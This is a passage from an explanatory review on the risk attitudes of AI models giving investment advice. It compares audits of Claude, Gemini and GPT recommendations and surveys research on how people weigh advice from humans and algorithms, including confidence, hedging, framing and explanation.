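Both models were more cautious than the professionals under both conditions, though in one case only slightly. ChatGPT was bolder than Gemini by almost a full step when the prompt gave only the client's details, but more cautious than Gemini when the prompt also included the adviser's profile. Testing only one of these prompts would have led to the wrong general conclusion about which model takes more risk.

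Professionals with riskier portfolios of their own were more likely to recommend the riskiest options to clients. The odds of recommending portfolio 6 or 7 were about 31% higher for each extra standard deviation of risk in an adviser's own holdings. Gemini, but not ChatGPT, showed the same pattern when the prompt described an adviser's holdings, even though the prompt included an instruction to disregard them. A company that gives its assistant a detailed character could therefore unintentionally change the riskiness of the assistant's advice.

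One reason not to read the gaps as differences in risk attitude is that the models also judged the clients to be more cautious than the professionals did. The models rated the clients' willingness to take risk at between 2.59 and 2.78 on a five-point scale, while the professionals' average rating was 3.15. If a model judges that a client dislikes risk, a safer portfolio is the right recommendation whatever the model's own attitude, and any mistake would be in its judgment of the client.

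The human advisers also answered in late 2019 and early 2020, several years before either model existed. European interest rates were close to zero then and have risen since, which makes bonds a better alternative to shares. Some of the gap between the human advisers and the models may therefore come from changed conditions between 2020 and the middle of the decade. Baeckström and Matkovskyy have no newer human answers to check this against.

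### Different models, identical clients

Comparing models with each other avoids the problem of old human data, because researchers can question all the models at the same time. In this kind of test, called an *advice audit*, researchers ask several models the same user questions and compare how risky the models' recommendations are.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* is a large audit of this kind. Each model advised each of 1,000 clients five times, choosing from three portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. GPT-5.5 chose the safest portfolio 48.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 47.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 27.8%. Claude recommended a riskier portfolio than GPT-5.5 did for 253 clients and a safer one for three.

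Random variation cannot explain this, because between 83% and 92% of clients, depending on the model, got the same recommendation all five times. Different forecasts of returns could still explain it.

All three models recommended the same portfolio for 72.9% of clients, so the choice of assistant would have made no difference to most people. For the rest, it could have changed the amount held in shares by at least 30 percentage points, the gap between neighbouring portfolios. Averaged over all clients, Claude recommended holding about six percentage points more in shares than Gemini did.

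Fish and colleagues tested the same three models as the audit, so the two studies can be compared. The first three columns of scores below are theirs, and the last is from the audit. A more negative lottery score means more risk aversion.

| Model | Questionnaire (1–7) | Lotteries with large prizes | Riskiness of written advice | Safest portfolio chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.16 | −0.40 | 0.26 | 27.8% |
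| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.51 | −0.35 | −0.06 | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.44 | 48.7% |

Claude stands out on the questionnaire and in the portfolios, while the other two models are tied on the first and nearly tied on the second. Going by the lottery scores, Claude would have seemed slightly the most cautious. Three models are too few to prove anything, but the match between questionnaire and portfolios is encouraging because different researchers ran the two studies, using different tasks. It also suggests that the questionnaire may be useful for financial advice as well as personal dilemmas.

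Claude's advice was not the riskiest for every client, however. The audit estimated a 37% chance that Gemini would recommend the riskiest portfolio to a single 45-year-old man who earns $300,000, has a moderate risk tolerance and is saving for a retirement 30 years away. The chance was 17% for Claude and 4% for GPT-5.5. Claude differed from the other models mostly by recommending the middle portfolio where they recommended the safest. Claude also recommended riskier portfolios for a child's education than for retirement, while the other two models recommended safer ones.

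Some models give advice that implies nearly the same risk aversion. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated what would happen to people who followed an assistant's advice on saving and investing every year from age 22. They then calculated how risk-averse an investor would have to be to choose the same path. On a standard scale where zero is risk-neutral, the value was 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. An investor with either value would give up about 9% of their spending to avoid an even chance of spending 20% more or 20% less.

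The same two models gave quite different advice on the personal dilemmas in Fish and colleagues' study. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.58 and GPT-5.2 scored −0.21, so Gemini's advice would be the riskier of the two about 69% of the time. One possible reason is that there are well-known rules of thumb for retirement saving but not for changing career. Choukhmane and colleagues found that both models relied heavily on such rules, for example by recommending round-number savings rates. If so, differences in risk attitude should show most on questions with few such rules.

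The share of a portfolio held in stocks also doesn't capture all of its risk. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5 and early versions of Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, and compared the answers with a global stock fund. The assistants' portfolios were riskier in several ways, including being more concentrated in American companies and in particular industries. The researchers attribute this to the models' training text, which mentions those companies more often. A cautious model could make the same mistake. The problem seems smaller in newer models, since GPT-5.2 put nearly all of its recommended stock holdings in diversified funds.

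### How much comes from the user's wording?

Two people in the same financial position can get different advice from the same assistant because they ask differently. Choukhmane and colleagues measured this by running their simulation with prompts from different groups of people while keeping incomes, investment returns and everything else the same. GPT-5.2 recommended putting 2.35 percentage points less in risky assets when the prompts came from people with low rather than high financial literacy, and 3.48 points less when they came from women rather than men.

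The gender gap could arise because men and women write different prompts or because the model treats the two genders differently. To separate these causes, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that did not mention the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each, regardless of who wrote it.

The total gap in this experiment was 1.46 points. Prompts that women wrote led to 0.92 points less in risky assets, regardless of the label. The female label reduced the share by another 0.54 points, no matter who wrote the prompt. So roughly two-thirds of the gap came from the wording and one-third from the model's reaction to the label. Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt, savings deposits and credit unions.

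This split explains why advice differs between users, but it does not show how much of the advice's overall riskiness comes from the model's attitude and how much comes from the user. Even the effect of wording depends on the model, because another model's advice might differ less between users who mention stocks and users who mention savings deposits.

Some of the response to wording is probably good tailoring, since a person who asks about savings deposits may well want something safe. The response to the label is harder to defend. Choukhmane and colleagues note that it could be a reasonable guess about risk tolerance or a stereotype from the training data. Either way, it is a guess about an individual based on a group average, and asking the user could have avoided the need to guess.

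Other models respond to gender differently. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, and the audit detected no effect of gender for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The client profiles stated risk tolerance, so the models had less to infer. A user who wants advice that depends less on the assistant's assumptions could likewise state how large a loss they could accept and when they will need the money. Assistants could still disagree, as the three models in the audit did for more than a quarter of the clients despite having this kind of information.

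## How much weight do people give to advice from people and machines?

If one assistant recommends 70% in shares and another 40%, the effect on a saver depends on how far the saver moves towards the recommendation they get. Psychologists have measured this shift since the 1990s in judge-adviser experiments. In most of these, participants answer factual questions, such as how far apart two cities are.

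Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran a typical advice experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their 202 participants looked at a photograph of a person, guessed the person's weight and rated their confidence in the guess. They then read an estimate of 163 pounds, which came either from an algorithm or from earlier participants, and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. An accurate final guess earned entry to a raffle for $10, so participants had a reason to use advice they thought was good. The researchers then calculated each participant's weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from the first guess to 163 pounds that the participant moved.

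### How far people move

In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) studied why people take advice. They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task and then offered them advice. Participants took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, which is consistent with wanting better answers. But even well-trained participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a way to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious. If so, people may rely more on advice when choosing a pension than when guessing a stranger's weight.

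Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, a pattern known as *egocentric discounting*. Logg and colleagues put the usual weight at 0.30 to 0.35. Pooling 346 results from 129 samples and 17,296 participants gives a slightly higher average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The true average may be a little lower, because studies that found little advice-taking seem less likely to have been published. The weight of 0.4 in the saver example is therefore close to the typical result in these experiments.

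People give moderately more weight to advisers who seem better. The average weight is 0.48 for advisers the experimenters presented as good, 0.37 for those they described neutrally and 0.32 for those they presented as poor. So people move about a third of the way even towards an adviser they have reason to doubt.

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or that 40% of people adopt it outright and the rest ignore it. Either way, the 30-point gap between the two assistants' recommendations would become an average gap of 12 points in the savers' portfolios, but in the second case the full 30-point gap would appear in the portfolios of 40% of savers. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, distinguished between these possibilities using more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. Compromise was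 the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. The mix varied a lot, and in some experiments more people declined the advice than compromised.

The measure also misses some effects. Researchers usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, as Logg and colleagues did. If a saver is advised to hold 70% in shares, finds that reckless, and cuts their holding from 50% to 45%, they would seem to have ignored the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer, because there is no distance to move. Such advice can still have an effect, since *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found that agreement can make overconfident people more overconfident.

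### Why people favour their own first answer

Suppose two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. If one of them gives the other's estimate a weight of *w*, the variance of the error shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

(1 − w)² + w²

The fraction is smallest at a weight of 0.5, where it is also 0.5. At a weight of 0.3, it is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. So people who move only 30% of the way toward the advice still get more than four-fifths of the possible improvement.

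Underweighting advice reduces accuracy more when the adviser is much better than the person taking the advice. Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 people. If those guesses were independent and had no shared bias, the best weight for the algorithm's estimate would be 314/315, or almost 1, but participants gave it a weight of 0.34.

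A common explanation, which *Seeking advice* calls the informational asymmetry account, is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. Yaniv (2012) found that "blindfolded" participants, who had other people's estimates but could not form their own, used those estimates better than participants who could, but were less confident in their answers. Forming their own answer first seems to make people worse at using advice.

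Overconfidence could produce the same pattern. Logg and colleagues found that people expected their own estimate to be more accurate than another participant's before either had made one. The informational account cannot explain this result, because participants had no reasons to compare at that stage.

Others doubt that discounting advice is a mistake. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* argues that favouring our own beliefs to some extent makes evolutionary sense, because other people may want to mislead us. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that participants bring habits from a world where too much trust can be very harmful. This explanation is plausible but hard to test against the others, because all of them predict a weight below 0.5.

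If people discount advice because they can't see the reasoning behind it, they should discount an AI assistant's advice less, since it usually writes out its reasons. If they are guarding against manipulation, their view of the company behind the assistant should matter more. If they are overconfident in their own judgment, neither written reasons nor trust in the company should reduce discounting much.

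### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

For years, the standard view was that people distrust advice from machines. A 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term *algorithm aversion*. According to Logg and colleagues, participants in that research chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecast or a human one, either their own or another participant's. One task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw how well the algorithm, the human or both had performed.

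In one study, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate on average than a person. They were more forgiving of human mistakes. But participants who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or had no clear preference. Later papers often cited the study as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, but it did not find one.

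Logg and colleagues measured how people respond before they have seen any mistakes. In most of their experiments, everyone received the same number and only its stated source differed:

| Task | Human source | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's weight | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's chart position of songs | Average of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
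| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A stranger's weight, repeated | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In every task, people gave the algorithm's advice 12 to 16 percentage points more weight than the human advice. But when Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, the average prediction was that people would give the human advice 14 points more weight.

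The two sets of findings are fairly consistent. People new to an algorithm tend to assume it is good at calculation, and seeing it make a mistake weakens that assumption. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found that human advisers may also lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

Visible mistakes may be rare in advice about risk, since it can take decades to find out whether a pension was well invested. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* argues that people lose confidence in an AI when it fails obviously, and trust it too much when a wrong answer is fluent and hard to check. A bold assistant's mistakes may also be easier to see than a cautious one's. A saver who followed advice to hold 70% in shares will notice a crash within days, while one who followed advice to hold 40% through a long boom may never calculate the gains they missed. If visible losses reduce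 trust, a bold assistant could lose influence faster than a cautious one that gave equally good advice, though none of these experiments tested this.

Expertise reduces the weight people give to any adviser. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals on four questions, including whether the UK would begin the formal process of leaving the EU by a certain date. The public gave more weight to the algorithm than to people, but the professionals heavily discounted both. This made the professionals less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. An assistant may likewise have less influence on an experienced investor, whether its advice is good or bad.

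People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on their control over the final answer. When participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Users of a chat assistant can always adjust its advice, for example by settling on 60% when it recommends 70%. Their situation is therefore closer to the experiments that found algorithm appreciation than to those that forced an all-or-nothing choice.

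### Do people adjust the weight to what the adviser knows?

A sensible person would give advice more weight when the adviser knows more than they do, and less when they know something the adviser doesn't. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) found that people adjust this weight far too little. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's roughly the same weight every time.

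Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and a shopkeeper predicts 140. If the shopkeeper always gives each prediction a weight of 0.5, she will settle on 120. That is too low if her 140 reflects a festival that the algorithm doesn't know about, and too high if it is only a hunch. In the experiment, using a constant weight raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Showing people which information the algorithm had used reduced error by 25%. Error fell by 34% with a further intervention that encouraged them to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked.

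Savers have private information of this kind. A saver who expects to lose their job next year has a good reason to hold less in shares than an assistant recommends, unless they have told the assistant. Savers who always move 40% of the way toward the advice will follow it too closely when their circumstances are unusual, and not closely enough when they disagree with it only because they know less about investing.

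If people gave advice a constant weight, an assistant's influence would be easier to predict, because the pass-through would be about the same for everyone. But the weight may depend on how far the advice is from a person's first answer. *Receiving other people's advice* found that people gave less weight to more distant advice, whereas Logg and colleagues found no such relationship in their photograph experiment. If distance does matter, very bold advice will move a cautious saver less than the simple formula predicts.

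Specialists are also poor at combining advice with their own judgment. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) describes research by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who had help from an AI. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and the AI rely on the same shadow in an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

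*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when AI advice helps. Part of the benefit depends on what the AI adds to the information a person already has. The model includes *correlation neglect*, the error of treating overlapping information as independent. Savers could easily make this error. If a saver and an assistant both learned the same rule of thumb about how much to hold in shares, the assistant's agreement adds little, but the saver may take it as independent confirmation.

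### ChatGPT, bankers and investment advice

Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, compared ChatGPT with a financial professional in three experiments with 1,176 participants, whose payment depended on their decisions. People followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than the professional's and were more satisfied with them. The difference shrank when participants saw interim results for their investments. Merkle attributes this to the results distracting them from the quality of the recommendations.

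Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes experiments with similar results, in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones. People's opinions about AI advisers may therefore help predict whether they consult one, but not how much its advice will change their minds once they have read it.

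The content of the advice may explain part of Merkle's result. Logg and colleagues changed only the label on a number, while Merkle's recommendations came from two different sources. People may have followed ChatGPT more because its recommendations were better or seemed more convincing, rather than because they preferred a machine.

A field experiment at a large German savings bank had a different result. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict whether borrowers would default on personal loans, and it was right about 73% of the time. Bankers at two branches then assessed loans with the program's help and made their own final recommendations.

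In late 2021, research assistants invited visitors to the branches to take part, and the analysis covers 130 of them. Each customer considered ten real past loans and had €100 for each one, which they could invest or keep. They made their decisions, received advice and decided again. At least 10% of customers would receive the actual outcome of one of their decisions. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned the source of the advice:

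- 45 customers received the program's advice.
- 42 received the advice of a banker who had used the program.
- 43 received that same banker's advice without learning about the program.

On the four loans where the program and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 68.3% of the time when it came from the program alone and 79.2% of the time when a banker had the final say over the advice. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 15.5 percentage points (standard error 4.6), after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions.

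The effect was 21.3 points (standard error 6.0) for loans that the adviser rated as riskier than moderate and 9.4 points (standard error 6.2) for the others. Only the first is statistically significant, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a human matters most when the investment is risky. But the difference between the two effects is 11.9 points, with a standard error of roughly 8.6 if the estimates are independent, so the results are compatible with no difference. A later online experiment showed a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

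The final analysis of the online experiment included 87 participants, who all saw the same advice with a stated accuracy of 70%. A banker's involvement raised agreement by 7.1 points (standard error 3.0), about half as much as in the branches. Confidence in bankers' skill does not explain the increase, since on average participants expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time. They reported more emotional trust when a banker was involved, but only if they had been unsure of their first decisions. In the branches, customers followed the banker about as closely whether or not they knew about the program. These results suggest that people found a banker's involvement reassuring, but did not think a banker and a program together would be more accurate.

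It is unclear why bank customers preferred the banker while Merkle's participants followed ChatGPT more. The bank's program gave a risk rating and a recommendation, without a conversation or a tailored explanation. The customers were also in a branch of their own bank, where they may give a banker's advice unusual weight, and they took part a year before ChatGPT existed. Not all newer experiments favour human advice, either. Work presented at the same 2026 symposium as Helmer and colleagues' found appreciation, not aversion, for advice from algorithms and from humans and algorithms together.

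Whether people take more risk when they follow advice more closely depends on what the adviser recommends. Some of the bank's advice was to keep the money, so a customer who trusted the banker might have invested less.

### Advice on matters of taste

Almost all of these experiments use questions with a correct answer, such as the stranger's weight or whether the borrower repays the loan. Averaging two estimates usually brings people closer to that answer because the errors partly cancel out. There is no correct attitude to risk, so if a saver finds a sure $8 as good as an even chance of winning $20, and an assistant's answers imply a value of $10, moving to $9 does not bring the saver closer to the truth.

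Less is known about how people use advice on matters of taste. Earlier research reviewed by Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on friends than on algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes. Their own experiments on songs and dating had different results, but participants were predicting a song's chart position or a stranger's opinion rather than saying what they liked themselves.

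The pooled judge-adviser results are not much clearer. When people knew little about the adviser's quality, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 on objective ones. But the first category combines ratings of service providers with forecasts of share prices. People may take more advice about share prices because they know little about them, so the higher weight may not apply to matters of taste. In a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Lyn Van Swol, people took more advice on a difficult factual question than on a question of personal taste.

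Advice to hold, say, 70% in shares combines a forecast of returns with a judgment about how much loss is bearable. An adviser may well know more about returns, but the saver should have the final say on how much loss to accept.

Suppose different forecasts account for 20 of the 30 points between the two assistants' recommendations, and different risk attitudes account for the other 10. A saver who could tell them apart might give the forecasts a weight of 0.4 and the attitudes a weight of 0.1. The final portfolios would then differ by 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 points, with 1 point due to the attitudes. But a saver who sees only the recommended percentage has to give both parts the same weight. If that weight is 0.4, the portfolios differ by 12 points, with 4 due to the attitudes. In this example, the saver takes on four times as much of the assistant's risk attitude as they would have chosen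 to, because they trust its forecasts.

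## What do confidence, framing and explanation add?

People tend to give confident advice more weight, so an adviser's confidence in the facts can affect how far their risk attitude spreads, even though being confident is different from recommending a bold course.

Suppose the saver who plans to hold 50% in shares gives firmly worded advice a weight of 0.5 and hedged advice a weight of 0.3. If only the bold assistant words its advice firmly, its recommendation of 70% moves the saver to 60%, and the cautious assistant's recommendation of 40% moves them to 47%. If only the cautious assistant words its advice firmly, the saver ends up at 56% after asking the bold assistant and 45% after asking the cautious one. Whichever assistant they ask, the saver takes more risk in the first case, although the recommendations are the same in both.

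### Confident advisers, before and after their mistakes show

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks they called 70% likely to rise did rise. The other gave more extreme estimates than their record justified. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two-thirds of students in Stone's research, which used 24 fictional stocks, would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

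Price and Stone explain this by a *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This assumption is often reasonable. In judge-adviser experiments by Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol (2001), confident advisers were more persuasive, but they reported their confidence sincerely and tended to be more confident when they were right.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, separated confidence from accuracy by inventing the advisers. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, then saw which ten-pound range the adviser favoured and how sure the adviser was. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30%, and each kind was either always right or always wrong over five photographs. In the second experiment, with 377 participants, the researchers also varied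 whether people could find out how accurate their adviser had been:

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight on confident advice | Weight on unconfident advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The weights are well above the usual 0.39, probably because participants knew their adviser had seen a full-body photograph. Confidence made a clear difference in the first two conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant when feedback was free. An earlier experiment with free feedback and 184 participants also found no effect of confidence on the weight people gave the advice.

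Visible mistakes hurt a confident adviser's reputation more than an unsure one's. In the earlier experiment, participants rated advisers who were confident and wrong at 2.23 out of 5 for credibility, against 2.84 for those who were unsure and wrong. But people were less likely to check a confident adviser, which made overconfidence less likely to be discovered. When participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

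A pension saver is most like the people who got no feedback. Even a crash would not show that putting 70% in shares was bad advice, since good advice can turn out badly. A confident tone could therefore keep increasing an assistant's influence for years.

Sounding confident may not work on everyone. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is very certain. Share prices are far from certain, so a reflective investor may see an assistant that sounds sure about them as less expert.

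### How people read a chatbot's confidence

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take a chatbot's unhedged statements as confident. It attributes this unhedged style partly to training, because the people who rate models' answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well users can tell when a model is likely to be right. The researchers defined a model's confidence as the probability it internally assigned to its answer. Participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

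When the researchers compared a randomly chosen right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the information about reliability in the models' internal confidence did not reach participants.

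In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. Participants' belief in the answer rose with each step in stated confidence and with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that writes three paragraphs in favour of shares may therefore be more convincing than one that writes a sentence in favour of bonds, even if the extra paragraphs contain nothing useful.

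When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, participants judged the model's reliability more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time, so when a hedge led them to doubt the model, they had no better answer to choose. A saver who already has a plan can fall back on it, so a hedge might change their decision more.

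Later work shows that hedges can reduce reliance if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only the AI's wrong answers cut acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and barely changed acceptance of correct answers. But the researchers placed those hedges using knowledge of which answers were wrong, which a real assistant lacks. When the system placed the hedges, acceptance of the errors it failed to flag went from 56% to 62%. That rise is small and may be noise, but it could also be because people took a missing hedge as a sign that an answer was safe.

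Models also use hedges inconsistently. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the ranking of confidence phrases by reliability changed from one set of questions to another, so a model's "probably" may mean different things in different subjects. Hedging also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 96% of GPT-4o's English answers expressed moderate or strong confidence, while most of its confidence phrases in Japanese were hedges.

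The format of a warning can change its effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens increased users' agreement with the AI, while marking it on the whole answer made users less confident in their own final answers.

These experiments mostly concern answers that are right or wrong. With advice about risk, it matters whether the uncertainty is about the recommendation or the investment. "I'm not sure that 40% in shares is right for you" gives the saver a reason to discount the advice. "Shares could lose a third of their value" is a confident statement about an uncertain investment, and it supports a cautious recommendation. An evaluation that counted both as hedging would combine two kinds of statement that may well have opposite effects.

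### What happens when a cautious assistant hedges or declines?

Suppose a saver plans to hold 80% in shares and a cautious assistant recommends 40%. If the saver gives the advice a weight of 0.4, they end at 64%. If hedging halves that weight to 0.2, they end at 72%, and if the assistant declines to answer, they stay at 80% or ask another assistant. Hedging and refusing, usually signs of caution, here lead to more risk-taking than a firm answer would. For a saver who plans to hold 20%, the firm answer leads to the most risk, with 28% in shares, compared with 24% after a hedged answer and 20% after a refusal.

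An AI declining to answer one question can also change how people treat its next answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people, who each made eight financial decisions on subjects such as retirement planning and debt. Each decision had two good options and some clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

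For half of the participants, roughly, the AI gave advice every time. For the others, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Those participants had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but in fact the researchers chose the gaps at random. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to a good option that they had not chosen. The share who switched depended on how expert they felt:

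| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Felt expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses is statistically significant, but the fall in one group is not significant by itself. In a population with this mix of people, the two changes would nearly cancel out, so the average would show almost no change.

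Among people who felt expert, occasionally withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it when their first answer was wrong. Over time, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% among those who always got advice, but rose from 61% to 67% among those who sometimes got none. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they have to reconcile every recommendation with it. Those who felt expert did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

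The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that an assistant that occasionally declines could gain influence over confident investors, who otherwise discount its advice most. This may not hold for refusals in general, because participants had read a favourable explanation of the gaps, whereas earlier studies reviewed by Wolczynski and colleagues found that safety refusals frustrate users. The researchers also classed the options by quality, not risk, so the results do not show whether following the advice more often meant taking more or less risk.

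### Gains, losses and identical options

*Framing* means describing the same options in different ways. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read about the lives each programme would save:

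- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Another group read about deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

Options A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, and all four save 200 people on average. Yet 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only 22% did when they were described as deaths. The usual explanation is that people avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it to escape a certain loss.

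One objection is that "saves 200 people" leaves unclear what happens to the other 400. Someone who reads it as "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer it. With real advice, a user may also reasonably take the adviser's choice of words as a hint about what the adviser favours.

Loss language can encourage or discourage risk, depending on which option it makes sound worse. In the disease problem, that was the certain option. When an assistant describes shares by their losses, that is probably the risky option. An assistant could describe a fund that rose in 15 of the past 20 years and fell in the other five as "up in three years out of four" or "down in one year out of four", and the second description is likely to attract fewer buyers.

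Two assistants could both recommend 60% in shares but frame the advice differently, and so lead people to different decisions. The pass-through formula would miss this effect because the recommendations are the same. To measure it, researchers would have to keep an assistant's options and recommendation fixed and change only the frame. The user's wording might also matter. Ge and colleagues found that gains and losses affect conversational models' choices more than people's, so a worried question about losses could change the recommendation.

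### Does explaining a recommendation help?

Explanations could make advice more influential by showing people why it suits them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which explanations increased reliance on AI without improving the decisions that people and AI made together. A large field trial found no increase in reliance.

In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) ran the trial with a leading French robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. The robo-adviser gave each client a risk profile from 2 to 10. Profile 2 put 70% of the money in a fund that protects the capital and 15% in shares, while profile 10 put all of it in shares. Clients could accept their profile or pick another before signing.

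The researchers randomly assigned some clients to see a chart with their recommendation. The chart showed what was typical of people with the same profile on factors such as investment horizon and attitude to risk. Over 105 days, clients signed 4,645 contracts. They accepted the recommended profile in 55.26% of cases with the chart and 54.63% without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, so the chart had at most a small effect on acceptance among these clients.

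Many of the clients who rejected the recommendation may have decided beforehand how much risk to take. Of the 2,093 contracts that departed from the recommendation, 1,645 carried more risk than recommended and 448 carried less. Among clients who rejected profile 8, more than 70% chose profile 10. A chart about typical clients is unlikely to change the mind of someone who came to buy only shares. The robo-adviser recommended less risk than these clients chose, and explaining its advice did not make them noticeably more cautious.

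The trial's analysis includes only people who signed a contract, so it would miss anyone the chart persuaded to leave. The trial is also limited as evidence about chatbots, because the chart described a group, while a chatbot can refer to a user's own circumstances and answer objections. The short rationale that Choi and colleagues tested in their pension experiment is closer to a chatbot's advice, though it is still not a conversation.

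### Human-like chatbots and perceived risk

A friendly manner might also make risky advice feel safer. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The researchers randomly varied its picture (a computer or a man's photograph), its name (a bot number or "David") and its conversational style. Participants then rated how human-like it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

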